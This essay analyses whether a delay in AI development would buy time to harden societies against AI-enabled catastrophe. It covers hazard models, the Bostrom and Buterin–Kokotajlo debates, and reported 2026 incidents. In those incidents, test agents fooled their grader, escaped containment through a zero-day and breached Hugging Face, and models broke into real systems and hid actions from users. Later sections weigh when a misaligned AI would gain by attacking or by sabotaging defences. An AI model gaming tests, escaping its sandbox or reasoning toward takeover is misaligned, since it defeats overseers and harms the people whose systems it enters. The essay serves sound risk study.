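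Amodei says this approach may be too slow, because Congress can take several years to act and in that time AI could go from a toy to what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He worried that even the recent, more serious policies were at least a year behind. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They say that building defences requires many agencies and organisations to cooperate, that the US government is bad at this, and that restrictions on a few companies are tempting because a president can impose them alone. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, though Amodei's argument implies that governments may not have time to do so.

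Much of the disagreement depends on what a restriction can achieve. Kapoor and Narayanan mostly discuss limits on who can use existing models, and they are right that these gain only months. They do not consider a cap on the largest training runs, which could postpone new capabilities by years. They accept mild measures, such as voluntary testing before release, partly because these can give defenders time to prepare.

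Defences that take weeks do not need a delay. A water company can take its controls off the internet now, and waiting for a cap would only leave it exposed for longer. For defences that take years, better policymaking can shorten the wait but not eliminate it, since transformers ordered today would take more than two years to arrive. A delay is therefore most useful where the defence takes years to build and the capability it protects against does not yet exist, although governments would still have to order the equipment.

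### Measuring readiness

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure how well a country could withstand attacks that use AI. They group their indicators into three kinds:

- **Vulnerability** covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services or poor public health.
- **Coping capacity** is what a country can use immediately after an attack, such as emergency services and medical stockpiles.
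- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term measures, such as training security staff and screening DNA orders.

A trial of the framework on Australia, using public data, pointed to weaknesses in medical stockpiles, purchase screening and government cybersecurity, but many of the figures were out of date. There was also no agreed standard for adequacy, so the trial could not show whether Australia was ready. The framework does not yet cover AI systems that escape human control.

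Rankings can also be badly wrong. Gandhi and colleagues found the Global Health Security Index useful because it publishes its detailed scores. But in October 2019 it ranked the United States the best prepared of 195 countries, and more than a million Americans later died of Covid-19.

Measuring performance directly should work better. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want regular national exercises, with public results, that measure how long it takes to start a clinical trial, enrol the first patient and share the data. They also want next-day genetic sequencing of priority samples at sites covering 80 percent of Americans within five years. Anthropic proposes that national cybersecurity agencies be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported software flaws as today, each in under seven days.

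Anthropic sends open-source maintainers about 21 reports of flaws a day. If maintainers took only about a week to repair each flaw, about 150 of those reports would be waiting at any time.

The table compares some recent measurements with targets that researchers, funders or companies have proposed.

| Measure | Latest result | Proposed target |
|---|---|---|
| DNA suppliers that stop a dangerous test order | 2 of 38 in 2023 | 90 percent |
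| US wastewater sites that can detect unknown pathogens | A small minority | All within five years |
| Open-source flaws from Anthropic awaiting repair | 4,458 | About 150, if repairs took a week |
| Known-exploited flaws that organisations fully patch | 26 percent | None agreed |
| Refrigeration devices exposed to the internet | More than 5,000 | None agreed |

Governments would need to choose such targets before a delay began. If AI development could resume only once the targets were met, AI companies would have a reason to argue for easy ones and people who wanted a permanent halt for impossible ones. Unannounced tests by an independent body would make the results harder to manipulate. For example, an inspector could ask a water company to run its pumps by hand that afternoon.

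## How much risk remains when capabilities grow again

Tests can show whether a defence works, but estimating how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe after AI development resumes also requires assumptions about how often attackers will try and how quickly they will improve.

### A simple model

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe here means something like a severe engineered pandemic or a national blackout lasting months. The hazard rate h depends on how many serious attempts people make and how many get past every layer of defence:

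h = n × q₁ × q₂ × …

Here n is the number of attempts per year, and each q is the share of attempts that one layer lets through. Of the three kinds of adaptation that Bernardi and colleagues describe, avoidance mostly lowers n, while defence and remedy lower the q values. If H is the sum of the yearly hazard rates over a period, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that period is:

risk = 1 − e^(−H)

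Suppose, for illustration, that attackers make two serious attempts a year after AI development resumes, and existing defences stop 99 percent of them. The base hazard is then 2 percent a year, so over ten years H is 0.2 and the risk of at least one successful attack is 18 percent.

Now suppose defenders add a sensitive layer, one that weakens as attackers improve. It lets through 10 percent of the remaining attempts in the first year. This share doubles every year to 80 percent in the fourth, then reaches 100 percent in the fifth. A robust layer would let through 20 percent every year.

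| New defence | H over ten years | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 18% |
| Sensitive layer | 0.15 | 14% |
| Robust layer | 0.04 | 4% |
| Both | 0.03 | 3% |

In the first year, the sensitive layer lets through half as many attempts as the robust one, so a government that compared them only then would choose the wrong one. The sensitive layer would do better if defenders kept updating it. If they held the share of attempts it lets through at 10 percent for the whole decade, the risk would be 2 percent.

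### What the delay contributes

A delay without hardening postpones the danger but leaves each stage of capability as dangerous as before. After a three-year delay, the first ten years of renewed growth would still carry an 18 percent risk. The risk over the next ten calendar years would fall, but only because they would include less of the dangerous period.

People could also use existing AI models to cause a catastrophe during the delay. Suppose that this adds a hazard of 0.5 percent a year and that the robust layer takes three years to build with or without a delay. The next table covers ten years of capability growth plus any delay before it.

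| | No hardening | Robust layer ready after three years |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 18% | 8% |
| Three-year delay | 19% | 5% |

Most of the reduction in risk comes from the hardening. The delay lowers the risk by a further three percentage points because the defenses are already in place when capabilities start growing again. Without hardening, the delay raises the risk slightly.

Each year of delay while the layer is unfinished adds 0.5 percentage points to H but avoids 1.6 points (80 percent of 2), because there is one less year of full-speed growth without the layer. Once the layer is ready, more delay only adds hazard, so in this example the best delay ends the day the layer is finished. If existing models caused a hazard above 1.6 percent a year, no delay would be worthwhile, even with hardening. This matters for cybersecurity, where downloadable models already support many attacks.

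### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the last row, funding for the robust layer stops after three years, and the share it lets through then rises by ten percentage points a year.

| Change | No new layer | Sensitive layer | Robust layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 14% | 4% | 3% |
| Ten times as many attempts | 86% | 78% | 33% | 26% |
| Base hazard grows 20% a year | 40% | 37% | 10% | 9% |
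| Robust layer decays | 18% | 14% | 9% | 8% |

Risk rises most when the number of attempts grows. A robust layer still stops four out of five, but with 20 serious attempts a year, enough get through to leave a one in three chance of catastrophe. The estimate in this row holds only if the extra attempts are as dangerous as the original ones. AI has made cyberattacks very cheap, but most cheap attacks are nowhere near capable of causing a catastrophe.

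The model also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of getting through. That assumption is wrong if the robust layer's 20 percent means that a fifth of possible targets never installed it. An attacker who could identify those targets would attack only them, and the layer would provide almost no protection.

Several layers may also fail for the same reason. Two independent robust layers that each let through 20 percent of attempts would together let through 4 percent, for a ten-year risk of 0.8 percent. But suppose one attempt in ten exploits a weakness the layers share, such as an administrator who can switch off both. If each layer still lets through 20 percent overall, the two together let through 11 percent, and the risk is 2.2 percent. Defenders would then gain more by removing the shared weakness than by adding a third layer that the same administrator controls.

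### A jump when development resumes

Chips and research methods might accumulate during a delay, and developers could then use them all at once. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists this problem, known as an overhang, among the ways a pause could backfire. He argues that the resulting burst of progress could be more dangerous than steady growth, partly because people would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first.

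The growth rates used earlier indicate the size of the jump. If a cap freezes training compute for three years while the supply of chips keeps growing fivefold a year, developers could train with 125 times as much compute once the cap is lifted. If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, that is about 1.8 years of normal progress at once. AI models would then be where they would have been without the freeze, and later capabilities would arrive no later than if it had never happened.

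The jump weakens sensitive layers most. In the example, the sensitive layer would let through 34 percent of attempts in the first year instead of 10 percent, and the ten-year risk would rise from 14 to 17 percent. The risk with the robust layer would stay at 4 percent. A complete halt to training could be worse, because developers would also have three years of untried methods. If these were as good as the methods they would otherwise have used, the sensitive layer would let through 80 percent of attempts in its first year and hardly lower the ten-year risk.

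These are worst cases, because AI companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training, and researchers would find fewer good methods if they could not test them at scale. Lawmakers could also raise a cap in steps. If they let training compute grow fivefold a year from the frozen level, there would be no jump and the 1.8-year delay would last. But developers with idle chips would have a strong reason to lobby against this.

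### State risk and transition risk

Whether waiting is itself dangerous depends on the kind of risk. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom with the distinction. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a particular condition, so it adds up over time. For example, if nobody can deflect asteroids, the chance that one hits the Earth is higher over twenty years than over ten. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from moving into a new condition and generally does not depend on how long the move takes.

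Misuse of AI models that anyone can download is mostly a state risk, since the danger lasts as long as people have the models and the targets are weak. Switching on the first superintelligent system would be closer to a transition risk. A delay prolongs state risks, so defenders have to use the time well enough to make up for the longer exposure. A delay does not by itself increase a transition risk, and it can lower the risk if people use the time to prepare. *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, reports that he doubted the value of faster computer hardware in large part because he thought the state risks of a world without advanced AI were low compared with the transition risk from AI.

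In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk of deploying AGI against the background hazard people face while they wait. By Bostrom's account of the model, people should stop waiting when the proportional gain in safety from another year falls to the level of that year's background hazard. Suppose the hazard is 0.5 percent a year. If another year of preparation would cut the transition risk from 10 to 8 percent, the chance of surviving the transition would rise from 90 to 92 percent, a gain of about 2.2 percent, so waiting would be worthwhile. If it would cut the risk only from 2 to 1.8 percent, the gain would be about 0.2 percent, and waiting would do more harm than good. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, though he considered any such estimate very speculative. He also warned that selfish people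 who value their own survival should be willing to accept even more risk.

### Which technology comes first

Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The page *Differential technological development* quotes Bostrom's 2002 argument that the order in which technologies arrive matters. He thought, for example, that getting nanotechnology before superintelligence would do little to make superintelligence safer. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to groups of technologies and compares it with climate policy, where governments promoted low-emission technologies to reduce the harm from others. Their earlier working paper, *Differential technology development*, notes that a technology can help by reducing the risk from another or by serving as a safer substitute for it.

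*Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness or distance from now* argues that the date a dangerous technology arrives may not matter in itself, but that a delay helps if it makes protective work more likely to come first. If every supplier screened DNA orders before AI could guide a novice through making a virus, it would matter much less whether that ability arrived in 2029 or 2035.

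A policy that slowed everything equally would not change whether defences or dangerous capabilities arrive first. A compute cap does better, because many defences do not need AI. But in biology, dangerous capabilities could still arrive first if small design tools kept improving while the cap held back better screening.

### Growth and existential risk

The economics paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) contains a result that seems to count against any delay. It covers existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In the paper's basic model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, so the risk from each level is its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there. If a level carries a hazard of 1 percent a year and society takes four years to pass through it, that level adds 0.04 to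 the cumulative hazard, H. If society passes through it twice as fast, it adds 0.02.

Slower growth therefore raises the total risk, or leaves it unchanged if catastrophe is certain anyway. In the example above, a delay without hardening likewise raised the risk from 18 to 19 percent. Stopping forever is the worst choice in this model because any constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe.

Their fuller model adds governments that can give up some consumption for safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a well-run government spends more on safety. The hazard rate rises at first and later falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In their simulation, the hazard is now about 0.1 percent a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year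 leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a three-year standstill would lower it by about 0.2 points, a small loss if the standstill produced defences that worked.

The result also covers only an acceleration of all technology together, whereas a compute cap slows one technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves with calendar time instead of with technology. The hazard rate is:

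h = A × (1 + t)⁻²

If the level of technology, A, grows with time, t, as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard falls fast enough for its sum over all time to be finite, so humanity may survive. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the sum is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Faster AI progress doesn't speed up much of the work of hardening. For example, a utility has to wait years for a transformer however fast AI improves, so slower AI development means that threats get less far ahead of defenses.

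Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risk. If doubling the pace of development doubles the yearly hazard but halves the time it lasts, the total risk stays the same. If it triples the yearly hazard instead, the total risk is 1.5 times as high, and slowing down is safer. The hazard could rise that steeply if inspectors and security teams can deal with only a few new dangers at a time.

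In their revised paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concluded that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog, this rate can be finite if risk rises steeply enough with the pace of experiments. The theory is therefore a good argument against permanent stagnation but doesn't settle whether a few years of slower AI growth would help.

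Their case for growth also depends on governments spending more on safety as they get richer. They accept that slowing down could lower risk if policy failed badly enough for long enough. American preparedness funding rises in a crisis and then disappears, which suggests that such failure is a real possibility. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if AI systems ran the economy and their values had been fixed before anyone understood that growth was dangerous, they might not take the necessary precautions.

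### What a delay costs

Advanced AI could also prevent deaths, and a delay would postpone that. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and assumes that superintelligence could make medicine good enough to keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. An average person would then live about another 1,400 years instead of 40. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy compared with never launching whenever:

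(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any x below about 97 percent. Waiting a while may still be better than launching immediately, because safety work can lower the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best delay in years is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens now, and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400) are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression inside the brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best under the formula. The table applies the formula to several cases.

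| Yearly fall in catastrophic risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 0.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting does little good if safety improves very slowly, and a short delay is enough if it improves very fast. The longest delays are therefore justified when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. Bostrom's more detailed models support moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. During the pause, researchers can study the actual system.

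That timing suits alignment research better than hardening, much of which takes years. Bostrom also says that waiting does more harm if AI models just short of this level make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons. Hardening would reduce that danger and so make a longer final pause acceptable.

Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count. The paper considers only people alive today, and he wrote that he would not argue that this is the correct view in a reply under *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on LessWrong. If future generations also count, extinction is a far greater loss than a few years' delay. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile on that basis if they reduced existential risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the 2026 paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent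 in present circumstances.

A delay that ends before superintelligence would lose far fewer lives than Bostrom's figures suggest. About 186 million people will die over three years at the present rate, but AI would prevent only some of those deaths. Bostrom doubts that near-superintelligent AI would reduce death rates quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials. If AI would have cut deaths by 1 percent, a three-year delay would lose about 1.9 million lives. In the earlier table, the delay with hardening lowered the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points. It would therefore save more lives than it lost if the catastrophe would kill more than about 60 million people, roughly the scale of the 1918 influenza. If AI would have cut deaths by 10 percent, the catastrophe would have to kill about 600 million.

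Bostrom lists other ways a pause could do harm. Development might move to less careful companies or into secret military programmes, rival countries might accuse each other of cheating, and the controls needed to enforce the pause might make governments more authoritarian. A temporary pause could also become permanent. He does not estimate how likely any of these is, and says his analysis does not by itself support a particular policy.

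### Which inputs have evidence

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Base hazard of 2% a year | A guess, since there are no comparable catastrophes to count |
| Number of serious attempts | Some evidence for ordinary cyberattacks, very little for engineered pandemics |
| How fast a sensitive layer weakens | A guess, although tests show that DNA screening can fail badly |
| Robust layer letting through 20% | A guess, with some measurements of incomplete coverage |
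| Layers failing together | Single incidents, but no general rate |
| Decay after funding stops | Historical examples, but no measured rate |
| Size of the jump at resumption | Growth in compute is fairly well measured, but efficiency growth and chip stocks are uncertain |
| Deaths that a delay would fail to prevent | The number of deaths is known, but AI's future effect on it is a guess |

In the refrigeration attacks in France, 17 percent of the exposed controllers were still online weeks later. This is one of the few measurements of coverage, and it is close to the example's 20 percent only by coincidence. Attackers can easily find the remaining controllers by scanning the internet.

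The comparison between layers is more reliable than the percentages. If the base hazard were 0.2 percent a year instead of 2 percent, the ten-year risk would be 2 percent with no new layer and 0.4 percent with the robust layer, still a reduction of about 80 percent. The percentage reduction shrinks only when the risk is very high, as in the row with ten times as many attempts.

Governments could replace some of the guesses with measurements. A team of testers could attack the same hospital repeatedly and record which layers of defense each attempt got through, to find out how often the layers failed together. Repeating the tests with each new AI model would show how quickly a sensitive layer weakened. Tests like these cannot measure how many people will try to cause a catastrophe, the input that changes the results most.

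## Whether hardening helps against AI systems that attack on their own

The risk model so far counts serious attempts regardless of who makes them. Some may come from AI systems acting on their own, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Researchers also worry that future systems with their own aims might take control from humans, which they call AI takeover. Such a system could run as thousands of copies and might already have legitimate access to the computers it needed.

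Toner leaves AI takeover out of her case for adaptation because societies have a lot of experience with new technologies that give criminals more powerful tools, but none with machines more capable than people.

### How agents got in during 2026

In July, OpenAI gave many agents cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes how the agents looked for ways to cheat and to fool their automated grader, and how this led to the attack on Hugging Face. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

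The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face used a malicious dataset to make the company's processing software run their code. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the agents then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face responded much as it would have to a human intrusion, by blocking the route the agents had used, rebuilding machines, replacing credentials and making sure that serious alerts reached staff within minutes.

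Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The models got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. One model also published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 systems ran it within about an hour. One was a security company's scanner, which apparently treated packages from the registry as safe to install.

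Better passwords, login checks and an isolated scanner would probably have prevented most of the harm to these three organisations. Ordinary security would have done less to keep OpenAI's agents inside their test environment, because they escaped through a zero-day. Closer monitoring could still have caught them sooner. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been hacking through systems for two months before anyone realised. Two of Anthropic's three victims had also noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

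Anthropic saw no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own. Its newest model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, while an older one continued. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents are too few to establish a trend. By May, METR had also documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of these agents tried to hide what they had done.

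The intrusions are good evidence that hardening works against current agents, because the agents mostly used weaknesses that human attackers also use. The intrusions are weaker evidence that hardening would work against a system that hides for years, as Volt Typhoon did, because OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test and sent tens of thousands of messages in the process.

### Amodei's botnet

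Amodei fears an AI swarm as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face but more capable. His window of 6 to 12 months from September 2026 runs from March to September 2027. He expects the possible damage to keep growing after that if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

A botnet persists if it captures machines at least as fast as their owners clean them. Suppose that, if every machine were vulnerable, each hijacked one would take over R others before its owner cleaned it. If only a share v of machines are vulnerable and the botnet chooses targets at random, the share it holds in the long run is:

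v − 1/R

If the result is zero or less, the botnet dies out. The values in the table are illustrations.

| Situation | v | R | Share of machines hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 100% | 5 | 80% |
| Owners repair half the machines | 50% | 5 | 30% |
| They also clean machines twice as fast | 50% | 2.5 | 10% |
| The swarm then spreads ten times as fast | 50% | 25 | 46% |
| It also finds new flaws in the repaired machines | 100% | 25 | 96% |

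Repairs and faster cleaning reduce the botnet from 80 percent of machines to 10 percent if the swarm's abilities stay fixed. A much faster swarm reverses much of that reduction, and one that finds new flaws reverses all of it. Owners would keep more of the benefit if they had disconnected machines or rebuilt their software to eliminate whole classes of flaws.

Most hijacked devices could send traffic or guess passwords but could not run a frontier model. If a developer shut down a rogue swarm, copies of it would need other powerful hardware to keep running. Protecting data centres and cloud accounts therefore matters more against this threat than against an ordinary criminal botnet, which can do a lot of damage with cameras and home routers.

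### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, published with Scott Alexander and others in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI system called Consensus-1 comes to control much of the world. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases, activates the diseases with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

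Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the scenario's forecast of cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI could cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest could install filters, lamps and sensors in buildings. Widespread sequencing would probably detect a silent disease before it reached everyone. Given such defences and his optimism about cybersecurity, he doubts that an AI system could count on a "clean victory", though it might still do terrible damage.

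His biological defences depend on three conditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, control physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control all of them.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once.
- Consensus-1 does not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

Buterin thinks the first condition could go either way, depending on choices governments make over the next few years. He focuses mostly on the other two because he thinks pessimists give up on them too easily.

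Buterin admits that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic on a short timescale in the present world. His argument relies on the very fast technological progress that *AI 2027* assumes. During a delay, defenders would have more years but would lose much of that progress. On the earlier estimates, ten years of steady work on air cleaning and warnings would cut transmission about threefold. The cut in Buterin's example is 18-fold, but that also includes stronger immunity.

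### Whether a partial defence would deter an attack

Buterin argues that defences could deter an AI system even if they did not work every time. A system that already held a powerful position would have a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail could be enough.

Suppose an AI system values complete control at 1 and defeat at 0, and expects an outcome worth w if it waits. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is greater than w. If it already runs much of the economy, w might be 0.95. Defences that cut its chance of success from 99 to 80 percent would then deter it, even though an attack would still probably succeed. But if its developer were about to replace it, w might be only 0.05, and it would gain by attacking even with a 10 percent chance of success.

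Deterrence also requires the system to know about the defences and believe they work. The system might wait until funding ran out and the filters stopped working, so defenders would have to maintain them indefinitely.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that Buterin's countermeasures could prevent a sudden total victory by the AI if the three conditions held, but argues that this would not necessarily stop it from winning the war that follows. Even if France's power grid resisted hacking, France would still have to defeat a huge army of robots and drones built in the United States and China. If the AI system could expect to win that war, it would lose little from a failed first strike, and the deterrent would be weak. Kokotajlo concedes that real events would probably be messier than the scenario.

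The researcher Lukas Finnveden replied that Buterin's first condition is meant to rule out a single AI-controlled military. He doubted that police forces with their own AI could compete with a national army. He thought that buying military AI from several companies might help, unless all of those systems were misaligned.

### How far ahead the leading system is

Kokotajlo accepts that a rival with a trustworthy AI could foil any particular plan of attack if it prepared carefully. But he expects the leading companies to buy, partner with or crush their competitors. He also thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large, because the stronger system might find a strategy that its rivals missed or sabotage their defences. He would be more hopeful if several US companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would still need an aligned AI, and he expects the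 extra work of aligning it to take that company more than three months.

Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, thought six months would matter little if building physical infrastructure took years. An attacker that needed factories and robots would have to wait for them too. This argument is much weaker for an attack carried out entirely through computers.

A six-month lead is larger when progress is faster. At the earlier growth rate of 15x a year, it amounts to a fourfold difference in effective compute. If AI-run research made progress five times as fast, it would amount to an almost 900-fold difference. A delay that prevented this acceleration would therefore keep rivals closer in effective compute, even if the lead in months stayed the same.

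A fixed compute cap could let trailing developers catch up with the leader. That could shorten the adaptation buffer, but it would also help meet Buterin's requirement that the second-strongest AI not be far behind the strongest. He thinks defence is unrealistic when one developer gets very far ahead, so he wants capabilities to spread enough to maintain a balance of power. Kokotajlo shares Buterin's concern about relying on a single dominant AI, but he prefers international control of AI development, partly because he thinks attackers generally have the advantage in this field.

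Rival AI systems would do little to limit one another if they cooperated against people. Finnveden thought misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate and divide the gains. Davidson replied that one of them might expose the others in return for a deal with humans, who could use legal institutions to make their promises credible. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, or that they could judge which AI was telling the truth. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that humans could not enforce any deal with a superintelligence.

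### Who builds and runs the defences

The alignment researcher Abram Demski pointed out in a comment on Kokotajlo's post that by the late stages of *AI 2027*, the best AI systems all belong to one coalition. New defences would come from those systems, which could fail to produce the defences that mattered or could produce poor versions of them.

Davidson suggested that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts draw up their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could train the model to stop holding back. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could enthusiastically pursue many defences while neglecting the few that would stop a takeover, and that staff would not agree on whether this neglect was suspicious. He had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI, and he conceded that the situation would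 be different if everyone at the company distrusted it.

The Hugging Face investigation had a mild version of this problem. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, because people could not have read all the data in time. Mother Jones reports that the investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. METR's chief scientist told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it.

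Commercial models blocked some of Hugging Face's requests because they contained attack code, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a different developer, on its own computers. This supports Buterin's view that defenders benefit when capable models are widely available. Demski worries that models from different companies may still share faults, because developers train them with similar methods and data.

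People can avoid some of this dependence by building defences before they hand the work to AI. An engineer can check that a relief valve or an air filter works without relying on an AI model. If utilities and hospitals used a delay to install such equipment and learn to maintain it, a later AI system could not sabotage its design, although it might still interfere with replacement parts.

### Whether people would still choose to defend themselves

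Buterin would protect people from highly persuasive AI by giving them their own AI that runs locally and is loyal to them. He cites Taiwan's Message Checker, a phone app that looks for scams and false rumours, as an early version. Giving everyone such an assistant in time would be very hard, so he suggests starting with politicians, officials and programmers who make important decisions.

Kokotajlo asks who would make a trustworthy AI assistant. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, nobody has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and the leading Chinese system is misaligned as well. American officials would have little reason to trust a Chinese assistant anyway.

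Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a broader objection before reading Buterin's essay. He asked why, if defensive AI reliably stayed ahead of harmful AI, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots. He added that even Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down laboratory research that makes pathogens more dangerous, let alone to invest heavily in defences.

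His examples show that defenders often act late, but the year 2000 repairs show that they sometimes finish in time. A commenter called Viliam thought a superintelligence could make preparation look foolish and distract people with other disputes. American preparedness funding has repeatedly disappeared without an AI arguing against it, so this might not be difficult.

### Attacks nobody has considered

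Demski's most basic objection is that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people can describe. If so, we would learn little about the overall danger by showing that disease, hacking and persuasion might each fail. Buterin's own biological argument leaves out mosquito-sized drones as well as mirror life, though he doubts that either would allow a sudden, clean victory.

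Buterin responds to a similar doubt about software. If the scenario's hundred million superintelligent copies could not write code without serious flaws, he says, people should reconsider whether superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes. His point is fair for software, but nobody can prove that a country has no other weaknesses.

Measures that don't depend on the method of attack help somewhat against AI systems that attack on their own. Food reserves, manual controls and spare transformers would be useful after many kinds of disaster, including unexpected ones. They would do little against an opponent that could come back and destroy them too.

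### How much protection to expect

Hardening should contain many agents like those of 2026 and make the rest easier to notice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly thinks that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. Hardening could also slow the spread of a more capable swarm of agents if defenders' own AI is not far behind, leaving people time to shut down the data centres running the swarm. There is little reason to expect hardening to work against a superintelligence that is far ahead and already runs the defences.

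The warning is valuable only if someone acts on it. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, said it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the incidents of six months earlier. Mother Jones also quotes her as doubting that there will be another such warning before it is too late. Her percentage is only an impression, but it is a reason to agree in advance on which incidents would lead developers to stop.

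In the earlier hazard model, a robust layer reduced the ten-year risk from 18 to 4 percent. To see how takeover risk would affect the total, suppose there is also a separate chance of takeover that hardening does not change.

| Chance of takeover | Total risk without the robust layer | Total risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 4% |
| 5% | 22% | 9% |
| 50% | 59% | 52% |

Hardening still removes more than half of the total risk at 5 percent, but only about an eighth at 50 percent, where making the AI itself safer would matter far more. Lifland does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help. If he is right, a delay long enough to finish the quicker defences could still leave most of the takeover risk in place.
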